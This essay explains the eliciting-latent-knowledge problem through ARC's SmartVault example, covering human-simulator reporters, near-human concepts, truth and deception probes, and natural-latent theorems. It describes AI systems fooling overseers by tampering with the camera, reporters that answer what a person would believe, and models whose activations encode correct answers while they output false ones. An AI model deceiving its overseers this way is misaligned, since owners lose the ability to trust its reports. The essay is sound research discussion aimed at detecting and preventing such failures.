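# AI concepts that match human concepts in training and diverge elsewhere

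## Background: asking a model what it knows

A model's latent knowledge is what it has worked out about the world, whether or not it reports it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report this, including facts that its questioners cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for ways to make powerful AI systems do what people intend.

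Asking a model what it knows would be much easier if the model used human concepts. But a neural network's concepts come from training, and they may differ from ours. Much discussion imagines an extreme case, in which the model's concepts have no recognisable human counterpart. In a milder case, they agree with human concepts on every training example but diverge in new situations or when someone searches very hard for options that score well. Researchers usually compare the two cases using ARC's set-up.

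### The SmartVault

In a thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and far too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate by hand, so the owner builds an AI system, the SmartVault, to operate them. Its core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video gets the highest rating.

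This works well enough for simple plans, in which the owner can see that a door closes, the robber stays outside and the diamond sits on its pedestal. Other plans are too complicated for any person to follow, so the owner has only the video to go on. Some plans with a reassuring video keep the diamond safe, while others put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and nothing in the search favors the safe ones. More cameras would help up to a point, and Christiano and colleagues think careful people should install them, but a capable enough planner might fool those too. They also dislike the prospect of an owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

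However, to predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the picture no longer matches the room. The network therefore contains the information that the diamond is gone, which is something everyone understands.

ARC's first idea is to train a reporter, a second output on the same network that reuses the predictor's inner computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train the reporter on cases they fully understand, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and the human labels are right. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

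That hope concerns cases unlike those in training. The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples come, together with how often each kind appears. A case outside that range is off-distribution. For example, a photograph of a dog at night is off-distribution for a network that learned to recognise dogs from daylight photographs, and a theft that leaves no trace a human could see is off-distribution for the reporter.

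### Two reporters with the same training score

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate how likely each value of the others is. Real networks are messier, as they acknowledge, but a decent method should handle a case this simple. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have no such variable and instead record what is at every point in space.

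A direct translator looks through the points to find the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers that spot, and answers accordingly. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and the action sequence, and gives that conclusion as its answer without using the points.

A little notation shows why training does not separate them. Write *z* for the values of the predictor's variables and *v* for the video and actions. Let *T* be the translation from the predictor's variables to the human's, *H* the inference a person makes from what is visible, and *A* the step that reads an answer to question *q* off the human variables. Then

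- the direct translator computes *A*(*q*, *T*(*z*));
- the human simulator computes *A*(*q*, *H*(*v*)).

The training set contains only cases that people judged correctly, so *H*(*v*) and *T*(*z*) agree on whatever the question asks about. The two formulas therefore give the same answers, and both reporters have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). Mislabelled cases would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce the person's mistake, while the direct translator's correct answer would be counted as an error.

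Now suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing the room undisturbed, then takes the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator outputs "no". The human simulator outputs "yes", because a person watching the video would see a diamond. If the screen later ripped in view of the camera, the human simulator would also output "no", because the person would notice. An owner who used the human simulator to choose plans would therefore still be selecting for tampering that nobody can see.

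Later work still uses the 2021 report's distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying strengths of oversight, uses both terms. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally restates the problem as training an agent to report honestly on variables hidden from the human. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher at ARC, still treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem.

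### Designing for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues approach the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible scenario in which the method produces a bad reporter. Even if the scenario is improbable, the builder has to find a new method unless they can show that the scenario contradicts itself or something we know.

The failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and its own predictions depend on the fact that the answer denies. One example is a thief swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original. It would not count if the thief replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, since people might disagree about how to describe that. ARC calls this restricted task the "narrow" version of the problem.

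In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results, since whoever devised the trick knows what happened. The breaker describes a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It catches every trick a human could devise but misses an attack that exploits a property of transistors no human understands. The builder then proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a network's numbers to reduce its error, may find such knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. As a last resort, the builder proposes that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. The breaker points out that the best model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or may keep the variable and change its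 meaning.

The standard is so strict mainly because a method that relies on people keeping up with the AI could work until AI reaches human level and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. A strict standard also saves time, because researchers can rule out many methods on paper in the time it would take to build and test one.

Christiano defends the approach at more length in *My research methodology*, where he shows how much he will revise a story before giving it up. In one of his cases, an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. He noticed that this is impossible, because no computer can run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then changed the story so that the AI reasons at a somewhat lower level than people do, or just in an alien but simpler way, and the objection it raised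 still held. To critics who say that no real network learns anything so tidy, he answers that he has seen no alignment method that works *because* models are messy, so a method that fails on simple reasoning will probably fail on complicated reasoning too.

That seems right as advice for someone designing a method, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen, because a strategy that fails on an exotic counterexample may still work on every system anyone builds.

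### When a model's concepts are not ours

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model uses and the concepts humans use for the same world. When ARC published its study, the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, gave the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That map is the *T* of the direct translator. The further apart the two ontologies are, the longer *T* may have to be, while a human simulator needs only the human's concepts and the video. (This is one reason why a plain preference for simple reporters might pick the wrong one.)

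Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch. The standard example is a difference in physics, where people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids and the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics and the AI uses vibrating strings. They find this kind useful for building examples but do not think it is very likely. They add that if it did happen, it might be one of the easier kinds to handle, because scientists could work out how the new structures make up the old ones.

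An AI might also use higher-level abstractions that humans lack. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. One could still derive claims about individuals from such principles, and the AI would presumably be good at predicting what individuals say. But it would make its forecasts without using the facts about people that we would want to ask about.

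They worried most, by far, about a "messy" mismatch, in which the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like concepts at all. The model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about particular things. Or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. Their example was the large language models of the day, in which researchers could recognise some structures and computations but could not understand many others.

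This ranking was a considered judgement, and its three authors offered it as no more than that. The fear of messy mismatches rests on how little anyone could interpret inside a language model in 2021, and the authors acknowledged that models might work mostly with human concepts that researchers had yet to find. They could not say whether matching up ontologies was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

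The breaker needs only a possible mismatch to win, so the worst-case method leaves open which mismatch real systems are likely to have. The three sketches also don't quite cover a concept that matches a human one on every familiar case and differs from it elsewhere. Finding out what trained networks contain requires looking inside them.

### Probes and how to score them

ARC currently aims to look inside a network and explain mechanistically why it predicts well in training, in order to foresee when its accuracy will drop on different inputs. Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, describes this plan in *Returning to ARC*. Most experiments use a less ambitious method, the probe.

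As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the layer's activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property, such as truth, from those numbers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use two recipes, of which the simpler is the difference of means. Average the activations for examples that have the property (μ⁺), average them for examples that lack it (μ⁻), and subtract:

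θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The probe scores a new activation *x* by computing the product θᵀ*x*. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0). A new statement with activations (2.5, 0.2) scores 5, and one with (1.2, 3) scores 2.4, so the probe ranks the first statement as more likely to be true.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

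Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the two tools on a small version of ARC's problem. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, for instance, a sum counts as true if its first digit is one too high. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and tested them on Bob's. On questions where the two disagree, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe matches Alice's correct answers, and 0 means that it matches Bob's errors. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training. So a model's activations can encode a correct answer while the model outputs a false one. But people already knew the answers to these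 questions, and we can learn little from the result about a model whose concept of the thing in question differs from ours.

A high AUROC on familiar data can also mislead. A probe for deception may have learned to detect deception, or something that happened to accompany it in the training examples, and a test on more examples of the same kind will not distinguish the two. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on off-distribution tests. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that such probes exceed 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but become very fragile when the inputs change. When Kumar added a variety of writing styles to the training data, the probes reached average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from that data. The fragility in that experiment came from narrow training data. Fixing it this way requires labelled examples of the new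 kind, and the owner of the SmartVault has none for a theft that no human can detect.

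## What a near-human concept is

A near-human concept matches a human concept on the training data but differs from it on some other cases. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote to a proposal that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. They write that if the model kept a variable for "diamond" but changed its meaning, this would be just as bad as having no such variable, or worse if people did not notice.

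A near-human concept can be worse than no matching concept because it can lead people to add wrong labels to the training set. Someone who finds a "diamond" variable in the new model, and sees it behave as expected whenever they check, carries on labelling and mixes wrong labels with right ones. If they had found no such variable, they would have known that they could not label the data and stopped.

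The footnote is about a model that people adopt as their own, but a network could also learn such a concept in ordinary training.

### The definition

Let a case be a complete description of a situation, including the facts that no camera shows. The human concept *h* gives a yes or a no for every case *x*, and so does the model's concept *m*. The value *h*(*x*) is the verdict people would give if they knew all the relevant facts, so a trick that fools an observer does not change it. The disagreement set is

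*D* = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*)}.

We write *P*(*D*) for the chance that a case drawn from the training distribution falls in *D*. Then *m* is a near-human version of *h* if *D* contains at least one case but *P*(*D*) is zero or very small.

*P*(*D*) doesn't have to be zero for the difference to stay hidden. The chance that *n* independent training examples all miss *D* is (1 − *P*(*D*))ⁿ. If one case in a million lies in *D*, a training set of 100,000 examples will miss it about 90% of the time, and so will a test set of the same size drawn in the same way. Once the system is in use, its cases come from some other distribution, *Q*, and a reporter that answers with *m* will be wrong at a rate of *Q*(*D*). The training score puts no limit on *Q*(*D*), so a reporter with a perfect score will be wrong a fifth of the time if a fifth of the new cases fall in *D*.

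The definition refers to a training distribution, so a concept can be near-human for one body of data and plainly wrong for another. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023). Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain came with it. A police AI with that concept would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients. *P*(*D*) is practically zero in the records of a nineteenth-century hospital, but a transplant unit routinely produces members of *D*. Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for the point at which features that used to occur together stop doing so. They think it can happen to any human concept that cannot be stated exactly in mathematics.

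### The diamond and its replica

In the vault example, let *h* be "the diamond is in the vault", meaning the particular stone the owner locked up, and let *m* be "a stone with exactly this physical make-up is in the vault". If a perfect replica replaced the owner's stone, *m* would be true and *h* false, and more careful physics would not distinguish the two stones. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and a perfect replica has just as many. That definition suits a machine whose task is to make diamond, but it doesn't help an owner who wants their own stone back.

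The table gives the verdicts of the two concepts in six cases, with the human simulator's answer for comparison.

| What happens | Human concept *h* | Model's concept *m* | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it behind a screen showing the room undisturbed | no | no | yes |
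| A thief secretly swaps it for a perfect replica | no | yes | yes |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect replica in view of the camera | no | yes | no |
| Someone secretly replaces its atoms one by one over many years | unsettled | yes | yes |

If training covers only undisturbed diamonds and obvious thefts that leave the pedestal empty, all three score perfectly. A reporter that used *m* would then also catch the thief with the screen, the sort of trick ARC built its problem around, so it would look like a success. But it would still output "yes" after a thief had driven off with the diamond and left a copy, and Christiano and colleagues count that as a central case of robbery.

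The owner can easily fix the problem with this particular *m* by staging a swap in front of the camera and labeling it "no". Training will then penalize a reporter that uses *m*. But other concepts will also agree with *h* on the enlarged training set, and an owner can only stage differences that someone has thought of.

Nate Soares suggests other near-human concepts in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a reply to Alex Turner. Turner had sketched a way to train an AI to value diamonds by putting one at the end of each task and rewarding the AI for reaching it. Soares expects such training to produce goals about glittering things, or about being near a diamond rather than about a diamond existing. The goal of being near a diamond fits Turner's set-up very well, because the AI gets its reward when it is near one, and nothing in the curriculum distinguishes this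 goal from the intended one.

Turner replied by asking why the AI would acquire these goals instead of a concern for diamonds, rather than in addition to it, and thought fairly simple changes to the training might solve the problem. Turner also argued that an AI with a strong concern for diamonds would reject any plan that led to fewer of them. That seems right, but it holds for whichever concept the AI uses to count diamonds. If that concept is *m*, the AI will reject plans that lead to less of *m* and will accept replicas.

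### Other ways to get a wrong "yes"

The model might have the right concept and a false belief. If the predictor has computed that a guard stopped the thief when the thief got away, even a perfect direct translator will output "yes". Better information would correct that error, but it would not correct *m*, which can still give "yes" even when the predictor has tracked the thief, the diamond and the replica in every detail.

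A model whose only concept of the diamond is *m* is not lying when it answers "yes", the diamond is in the vault. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who compared techniques for making models honest and for detecting their lies, define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and this model believes that the diamond is in the vault. They imagine a "truth serum" that would make a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge, but the serum would not change this model's answer. A lie detector that looks for a gap between what a model believes and what it outputs would find none.

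The human simulator is harder to distinguish, because "a person watching would think the diamond is there" meets the bare definition of a near-human concept. It agrees with *h* throughout training, and its disagreement set consists of the cases that would fool the person. In practice, it differs from the replica concept because it is wrong only where people are, so giving the observer a better view improves its answers. The replica concept is wrong even when the swap happens in full view, and a better camera doesn't help.

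The border between near-human concepts and an alien ontology is also blurred because it depends partly on the length of a translation. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (John Wentworth, 2024) describes an extreme version of an alien ontology, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's internal language, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. In the version Wentworth takes more seriously, the translation exists but is long, so anyone trying to instil a human concept would need great precision. A near-human concept has a short translation that works nearly everywhere, such as replacing "the diamond" with *m*.

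Yet the failure of Wentworth's alien AI has the same structure as the replica swap. The AI may care about keeping "humans" around, by its own conception of the word, and then replace us with something that fits that conception and takes fewer resources. If an alien concept happens to match human verdicts on ordinary cases, nobody can tell it from a near-human one by its answers to those cases. The two differ inside the network, in how much work it takes to get from the model's variables to the human answer in those cases.

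### What people call a tree

Leo Gao (2023), in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, asks what a network would learn about trees from predicting people. People follow some procedure that labels what they see as "tree" or "not a tree". Representing the output of that procedure would help the network predict how people behave around things that look like trees to them. But if someone replaced a tree with a papier-mâché one, a person who couldn't see the difference would still call it a tree.

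When people call something a tree, they are also trying to pick out what is "actually" a tree, beyond their own first impression. Gao tries to define this as the verdict people would reach after a learning process they endorse, such as studying a biology textbook. But that process might take extremely long, never settle, or settle on something other than what is "actually" a tree, so Gao suspects that the concept may not be well defined. Even if it is, it is much less useful for predicting people than the fallible procedure they really use. A network trained on human text therefore has much more reason to learn what people call a tree than what is actually a tree.

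Here *h* is "this is actually a tree", *m* is "people would call this a tree", and *D* includes every fake that people would call a tree. A commenter objected that an AI would have to learn the real concept if it were trained on live feedback from a person who wants a real tree cut down. Gao answered that the feedback would come from the same procedure, which a papier-mâché tree can fool.

In this example, the network may not have *h* at all, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in the vault story. ARC's predictor has to register the theft in some form, because the theft affects what the camera will show later. But a predictor of human behaviour may never need to represent whether a convincing fake is a tree. Gao hopes that "actually a tree" will turn out to be useful for predicting the world, or easy to derive from something that is. A sizeable part of Gao's remaining optimism depends on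 this, but Gao also expects a model's best-guess concepts to move further from ours as the model becomes more capable.

### What a truthful answer would be

Christiano and colleagues describe direct translation as two steps, one from the predictor's variables to reality and one from reality to the human's variables. They admit they have no precise way to specify the result, or even to say why it should exist. What direct translation can achieve depends on which of three situations holds.

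(a) *The model holds both* m *and* h. A network might plan using "a stone with this make-up is in the vault" and also represent what owners mean by "my diamond". The truthful answer is then the one reached by applying *h* to what the model believes, and the difficulty is getting the model to answer using *h* rather than *m*. Christiano and colleagues say that a model understands a question if, for instance, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the terms mean. Many language models could presumably predict that an owner would not accept a replica as the same diamond. For concepts that people discuss this much, situation (a) is probably common.

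(b) *The model holds only* m. None of its variables encodes whether *h* applies. The predictor may still represent where each stone went, and the truthful answer, that the owner's diamond is gone, follows from that information. But the answer still has to be derived. Gao compares this to a person in a room with a computer that is running a molecule-by-molecule simulation. The person may understand that we want to know what is really happening and still find it hard to work that out from the molecules. If training never required this derivation, the network will not have learned to do it.

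There may also be nothing to derive. If the predictor does not distinguish the two stones in any way, it has no latent knowledge of the swap and could truthfully report only that it cannot tell them apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI concepts to be far stranger than Wentworth does, suggests in a reply to Wentworth that an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because ease is not a feature of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead have categories for how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem.

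(c) *The human concept gives no settled verdict.* This drops the assumption that *h* gives a yes or no in every case. If someone has replaced the diamond's atoms one by one, people who know every fact may still disagree about whether the owner's diamond is in the vault. A bare "yes" or "no" would mislead, so a truthful reporter would describe what happened and add that the ordinary concept does not decide the question. The model's own concept may well give a firm verdict, and a person who sees only that verdict cannot tell that the firmness comes from *m*.

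Situations (a) and (b) are about what a model contains, while (c) is about a particular case, so (c) can occur with either kind of model.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the worry about near-human concepts becomes an argument:

1. Models trained on human data form concepts that match ours on that data.
2. Such a match does not show which concept the model has.
3. New situations and optimization reach the disagreement set.
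4. In some of those cases the human answer is settled and matters.

A model with a near-human concept can pass every test that people know how to label and still give a false answer to an important question, without lying or getting any fact wrong.

No single text seems to state all of this as an argument about truthful answers. Perhaps the closest is *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reconstruction, current methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, the world such AIs most want is worthless to us, and superintelligent ones will be able to get it. Carlsmith then generalizes the argument by replacing "strange" with "not exactly right", which brings it close to the near-human case. But the argument is about what AIs want,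 and an AI that wants nothing could still use the wrong concept when it reports on the vault.

Carlsmith also gives the clearest support for the first premise. Training on a vast amount of human writing plausibly gives a model human-like representations of ideas such as honesty and harmlessness early on. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise, though Carlsmith warns of serious selection effects in that evidence. Wentworth likewise expects most human concepts to translate into a strong AI's ontology, and gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that they won't. Even Yudkowsky accepts part of the premise. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects less overlap for concepts to do with action, and much less for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, which he thinks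 include human values.

The second premise is the least disputed. Christiano and colleagues observe that many different reporters will do well in training and that some of them will behave badly off-distribution. Franklin and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass that learns to tell white from green. They also cite a real system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, which treat the condition. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that, in the later training that shapes a language model's behaviour, the data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely specifies where it should stop.

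The third premise covers two routes into *D*. The world can change, as it did when surgeons learned to stop and restart a heart, or a system can search for cases that score well. Franklin and colleagues connect the search route with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Selecting hard for a proxy selects for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal. Yudkowsky has argued that this would defeat even an attempt to build an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. As Carlsmith explains the argument in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the AI would be driven towards borderline paperclips that it classifies differently from us. Having it ask us about each one would only move the problem to borderline cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes".

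Carlsmith answers that a concept has to withstand only the optimization that a given AI will actually apply to it. An AI that checks its conduct against a concept of honesty, without trying to be as honest as possible, applies less optimization to that concept. Gao similarly conceded to a commenter that a fallible human concept might be good enough for a system that is not optimizing very hard. These replies limit the third premise without refuting it. The problem remains for the SmartVault, which picks the highest-scoring plan from a great many. If the score depends on *m*, nothing in the search favours keeping the diamond over replacing it.

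The fourth premise comes from ARC's narrow version of the problem, which includes only failures where the right answer is clear. The main doubts about it come from Carlsmith, who suggests that when it becomes unclear how a concept applies, the question often matters less too, and that an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty ("schmonesty") might still be honest in every case that matters. He adds that classifying the worst things an AI could do as bad, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, takes no sophisticated philosophy. This gives some reason to expect that *m* will agree with *h* about such acts, but if the two ever did disagree about one, the human answer would be settled and would matter a great deal.

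The second premise is only that *m* might differ from *h*, so the conclusion is about what can happen. To show that near-human concepts are the more likely danger, we would also need to know how often training produces a concept other than *h*, and how rarely it produces an alien one. The last two premises are also hard to satisfy together, because the less familiar a case is, the more easily it falls in *D*, but the less likely people are to have a settled verdict on it. The secret swap meets both conditions because the method is new and the result is an ordinary theft.

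## Do models form human-like concepts?

The first premise is that models trained on human data form concepts that match ours on that data. It would be false if models' concepts were entirely alien, and true but harmless if their concepts were identical to ours and so never disagreed with them. For everyday concepts, evidence from recent models counts fairly strongly against the view that they are alien. The evidence is much weaker on whether they are identical to ours or only close to ours, because almost every study compares people and models on familiar cases, where we would expect the same results either way.

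### What people expect

In a well-known statement of the alien view, Eliezer Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, an early large language model. He argued that nobody could read its matrices of numbers, and that even if somebody could, the contents would very likely not translate into thoughts a person could follow. John Wentworth quotes the passage in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and concludes that Yudkowsky mostly rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that any capable learner would find many of the same concepts humans use. Wentworth accepts the hypothesis but sees a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable.

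Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was much milder than the passage and allows for some overlap on predictive concepts such as electrons. He expects the largest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. When a reader asked for examples, someone offered "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another reader disputed "marriage", because after a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may hold that the couple were never married while others hold that they were. If people can't agree on which of their own concepts are reflective, Yudkowsky's prediction will be hard to check.

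On his view, whether the SmartVault has the right concept depends largely on what we ask it. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is mostly a question about the environment, so even Yudkowsky might expect the system to have something close to the right concept. "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" depends on what people count as tampering, and therefore on their purposes.

One commenter thought an AI would learn the reflective concepts anyway, as facts about people, because what people do depends on what they value, and a good predictor of people needs variables for those values. The commenter added that it is easier to predict students' mistakes on a maths problem if you know the right answer. The same reasoning weakens Gao's argument about the papier-mâché tree, because a network that has to predict what happens when someone saws into the tree will do better if it can tell wood from paper.

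Gao expects AI concepts to move further from ours, especially once AI passes human level, and gives reasons to expect some strangeness already. Predicting internet text is an odd task that people are very bad at. Language models also receive text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. In the list Gao cites, "tree" has four unrelated numbers, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and all the meanings of "tree" share those numbers. Gao also observed in 2023 that most neurons looked like gibberish, and that those that seemed readable often became mysterious on closer inspection, but did not consider this strong evidence.

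Carlsmith thinks that human text gives models human-like representations early, and he contrasts this with evolution. Natural selection could not have aimed human motives at "inclusive genetic fitness", because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model plausibly has a concept of honesty much earlier in the process that shapes its conduct. Carlsmith would judge how human-like a system is by its behaviour as a whole, including off-distribution, and not by whether its circuits resemble ours. He thinks current models do fairly well by that standard, although he finds it quite plausible that their motives are strange underneath. But a concept that differs from ours only on rare inputs will look human in nearly any sample of behaviour.

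### Why different learners might converge

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can make identical predictions about the world with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin *Natural Latents* with this problem, then observe that minds seem to converge anyway. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely identified its possible meanings before they heard it. Engineers can merge parts of different neural networks into a working system, which would be surprising if each network represented information in its own way.

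The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes this convergence to the structure of the world. In steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Most details of one part of the world are useless for predicting a distant part. The position of a molecule at one end of a gas tank tells you practically nothing about the molecules at the other end.
2. A little information does carry over. If the gas has settled, the temperature at one end tells you the temperature at the other.
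3. A learner with limited capacity that has to predict one part from another will tend to keep that little and drop the rest. A learner that has to cope with unreliable inputs will tend to track whatever it can recover from many places, which is often the same information.
4. People and AIs that learn from the same world will therefore share many concepts, and the translation between them will be short.

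The third step is the least secure. Wentworth and Lorell expect it to hold for optimized systems, but they rely on intuition and do not prove it. A large network also has room for much more than the most economical summary.

### What the theorem guarantees

What they do prove concerns translation. Suppose a person and an AI both observe two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as detailed readings from two separate chunks of gas. Each of them explains the readings with a latent variable, a quantity that they infer and do not observe directly. Call the person's Λ_H and the AI's Λ_M. The theorem has three conditions:

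- **Agreement.** The person and the AI assign the same probabilities to the observations: *P*_H(*X*₁, *X*₂) = *P*_M(*X*₁, *X*₂).
- **Mediation.** Each latent accounts for everything that links the two observations, so that *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out the person's latent: Λ_H = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is at least approximately a natural latent for the gas, since each chunk reveals it and the chunks have almost nothing else in common. The theorem is that if Λ_H is natural, then Λ_M determines it, whatever Λ_M is.

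When Λ_M is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent by mediation, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But by redundancy they are also always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Λ_M also fixes Λ_H.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the redundancy condition is necessary for a guarantee that covers every AI. The AI could use *X*₁ itself as its latent, since *X*₁ trivially accounts for everything that links it to *X*₂, or it could use *X*₂. Λ_H must therefore be readable from each observation alone, which is what the condition requires.

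This result counts substantially against the extreme alien picture. The temperature is a function of the AI's variables, however odd they are, so a direct translator exists in principle for a concept of this kind. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the translation can be, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that finding out which words refer to which latents is still hard. Natural latents also don't always exist. And the agreement condition excludes observations the AI predicts better than we do, which are the ones an owner would most want to ask the SmartVault about.

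### Moving to another distribution

Natural latents are usually approximate in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to allow small errors. They measure these errors in bits of entropy, or remaining uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. Their worked example shows how a change in the distribution affects such a guarantee.

Someone picks a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flips it 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The majority is nearly always the same in both batches, so the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the error comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

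Now suppose every coin is fair. Knowing the bias no longer helps, and the uncertainty about the majority rises to about one bit, the same as for a single fair coin toss. The theorem still holds but no longer gives a useful bound, because redundancy fails for the new coins. An approximate guarantee on one distribution may not hold on another, because the error is an average and the new distribution may consist entirely of cases that had little weight in that average.

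An exact guarantee can also fail outside training. For example, two cameras might photograph the vault's pedestal from different sides, with nothing linking the photographs except whether a stone is there. If nobody ever swaps the diamond in training, "the owner's diamond is in the vault" (*h*) and "a stone with this make-up is in the vault" (*m*) always have the same truth value, so both are natural latents and each is a function of the other. Once thieves start using perfect replicas, each photograph still reveals *m* but not *h*, and the theorem still guarantees a translation for *m* but not for *h*. If the training data instead contained one swap in a million cases, *m* would leave at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about *h*, an error so small that hardly anyone would notice it.

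If no kind of case is more than *k* times as common in use as in training, then the probability that the model's concept and the human one disagree in use, *Q*(*D*), is at most *k* times the probability that they disagree in training, *P*(*D*). For example, if *P*(*D*) is one in a million and *k* is 100, the error rate in use is at most one in 10,000. This bound doesn't apply when a kind of case occurs in use but never in training, because no finite *k* meets the condition.

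### What single neurons respond to

Whether trained networks contain anything like our concepts is an empirical question. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes that part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it takes away whatever the concept contributed to the prediction. After reviewing the evidence, Freiesleben concluded that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, such as textures that help classify images but that people do not use. He also describes a idea similar to near-human concepts from the philosopher Florian Boge, who thinks that networks develop proxies, which function like a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning.

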